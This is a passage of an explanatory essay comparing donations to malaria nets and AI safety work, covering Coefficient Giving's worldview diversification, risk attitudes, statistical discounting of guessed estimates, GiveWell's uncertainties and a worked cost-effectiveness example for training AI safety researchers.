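Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the bulletin and also gives heavily to malaria. It doesn't put all its causes on one scale. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains that it divides its money between four sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One favours measurable help for people now, mostly the world's poorest. The other three favour preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress and animal welfare, respectively.

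It mainly argues that people who disagree about values may have no common unit in which to compare them. For example, a donor might think it equally likely that only people alive today count and that future people count fully. An AI grant does half as much good as a grant of the same size for malaria nets on the first view, and 1,000 times as much on the second.

If the donor measures value in nets grants, the AI grant is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000, or about 500 nets grants. If the donor measures value in AI grants, the nets grant is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about one AI grant. The AI grant therefore comes out as either 500 times as good or about equally good, depending only on the unit.

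Coefficient Giving avoids that choice by dividing its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard, and it acknowledges the objection that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that one. Diminishing returns are a more practical reason to divide the money, since the best malaria grants and the best AI grants may both be better than the hundredth-best grant of either kind.

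In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). In the same announcement, it said it expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety that year, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically. In November, it raised its total commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for more work on malaria.

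So one of the world's most analytical donors may spend roughly equal amounts on the two causes this year. That wouldn't show that a dollar does equal good in each, because the letter describes moving money until returns are equal within causes, and only sometimes across them. Separate budgets keep the whole allocation from depending on one disputed number, but somebody still has to choose the size of each budget without a formula.

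### Donors who dislike long odds

Rethink Priorities, a research group, tries to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk on one scale, using a cross-cause model it published in 2023. Users enter ranges instead of single figures, and the model runs many simulations. It allows for the chance that a project to reduce AI risk achieves nothing or makes things worse. The group also studied how the ranking changes for donors who don't simply maximise expected value.

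Suppose $1 million for nets will almost certainly save 200 people, while $1 million for AI safety has a 1-in-20-million chance of preventing extinction. The AI grant saves 400 people in expectation, twice as many as the nets. But a donor who wants to be confident of making a difference will choose the nets, because the AI grant will almost certainly achieve nothing. A donor who distrusts odds that nobody can check will also choose the nets. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, such as extinction, will choose AI safety.

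"Risk-averse" donors can therefore disagree completely. None of these attitudes is the same as η, which concerns the value of an extra dollar. Wanting to be the one who made a difference is a questionable reason to choose a charity, and it is easier to dismiss than distrust of unverifiable odds. If 1,000 donors each turn down the AI grant because they want to be the one who made a difference, the group saves half as many people in expectation as it could have.

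### Trials against guesses

People who favour measured results have a good statistical argument. A very high estimate is more likely to be a mistake if it comes from a guess than from a trial, so analysts should lower estimates based on guesses by more.

Suppose a typical charity scores 1, and two in three charities score between about 1/3 and 3. Trials give malaria nets a score of 10, with a likely error of about a quarter. Experts guess that AI safety scores 100, but such guesses are often wrong by a factor of ten. A statistician who combined each estimate with the general spread of charities would lower the score for nets to about 9 and the score for AI safety to about 2.5.

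The result depends on how much charities' scores vary. If two-thirds of charities score between 0.1 and 10, the statistician lowers AI safety's score only to about 10, the same as the nets. Differences that large are plausible. In the health data that 80,000 Hours uses, the best treatments were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median, although mistakes in the original analysis had exaggerated the top result.

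GiveWell's estimates also depend on many judgments. In its example, giving malaria medicine to 1 million children saves 2,500 lives a year. Over five years that makes 12,500 lives, but only 2,500, or 80% fewer, if the medicine saves the same vulnerable children each year. The critique *GiveWell should fund an SMC replication* points out that in two trials of the medicine alone, five of 1,139 children died without it and four of 1,122 died with it. Those are far too few deaths to show whether the medicine prevents them. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* acknowledges that GiveWell relied too readily on noisy disease data, and that ignoring the overlap with an antibiotic programme could exaggerate the benefits of vitamin A by about 20%.

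These problems are serious, but they are smaller than the uncertainty about AI. If every life cost five times as much to save as GiveWell thinks, the AI programme would still have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.005 points to match the nets, five times what the invented programme achieves. Estimates of what AI safety work achieves can easily differ by a factor of 100. Researchers can also check the nets again next year, but they may never find out whether a given AI grant prevented anything.

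The case against relying on trials is that only some kinds of work have them. A donor who insisted on them in 2015 would have funded no AI safety research. Coefficient Giving began funding it that year and says the grants felt highly speculative at the time. It now counts some of them among its biggest successes. A funder picking out its own successes ten years later is a biased judge, but the field did need money before it could produce evidence. The lack of a trial is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate, even by a lot, but not to set it to zero.

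### What particular programmes achieve

Funders have tried to measure the effects of individual AI safety programmes, but they mostly count people and papers. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, is one of the better documented programmes. According to Coefficient Giving, it began as a student side project, received a $250,000 grant in 2019 and had five fellows in its first group. It now trains groups of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

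That growth is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway, or how much their work lowers the risk. An analyst can at least work out what they would have to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme spends $1 million to train 20 people, and four of them become safety researchers who would otherwise have done something unrelated. Paying those four costs another $8 million over ten years. The same $9 million would save 1,800 people if it went to GiveWell's charities. To match that, the four researchers together would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 4.4 million.

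80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. If each of them had the same effect as the four, the whole field would cut the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points over the decade. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, that is about 0.6% of the risk, which seems a modest reduction to expect from 1,000 people. Leaving out the salaries would have made the required reduction look nine times easier to achieve.

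The calculation assumes that none of the four does any harm, for example by speeding up AI development. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. The method made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into popular products. People still disagree about whether it lowered the overall risk.

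If two of the four researchers raised the risk by as much as the other two lowered it, the programme would achieve nothing. An AI safety programme that goes wrong could also leave everyone in more danger, whereas a failed nets programme usually just wastes money.
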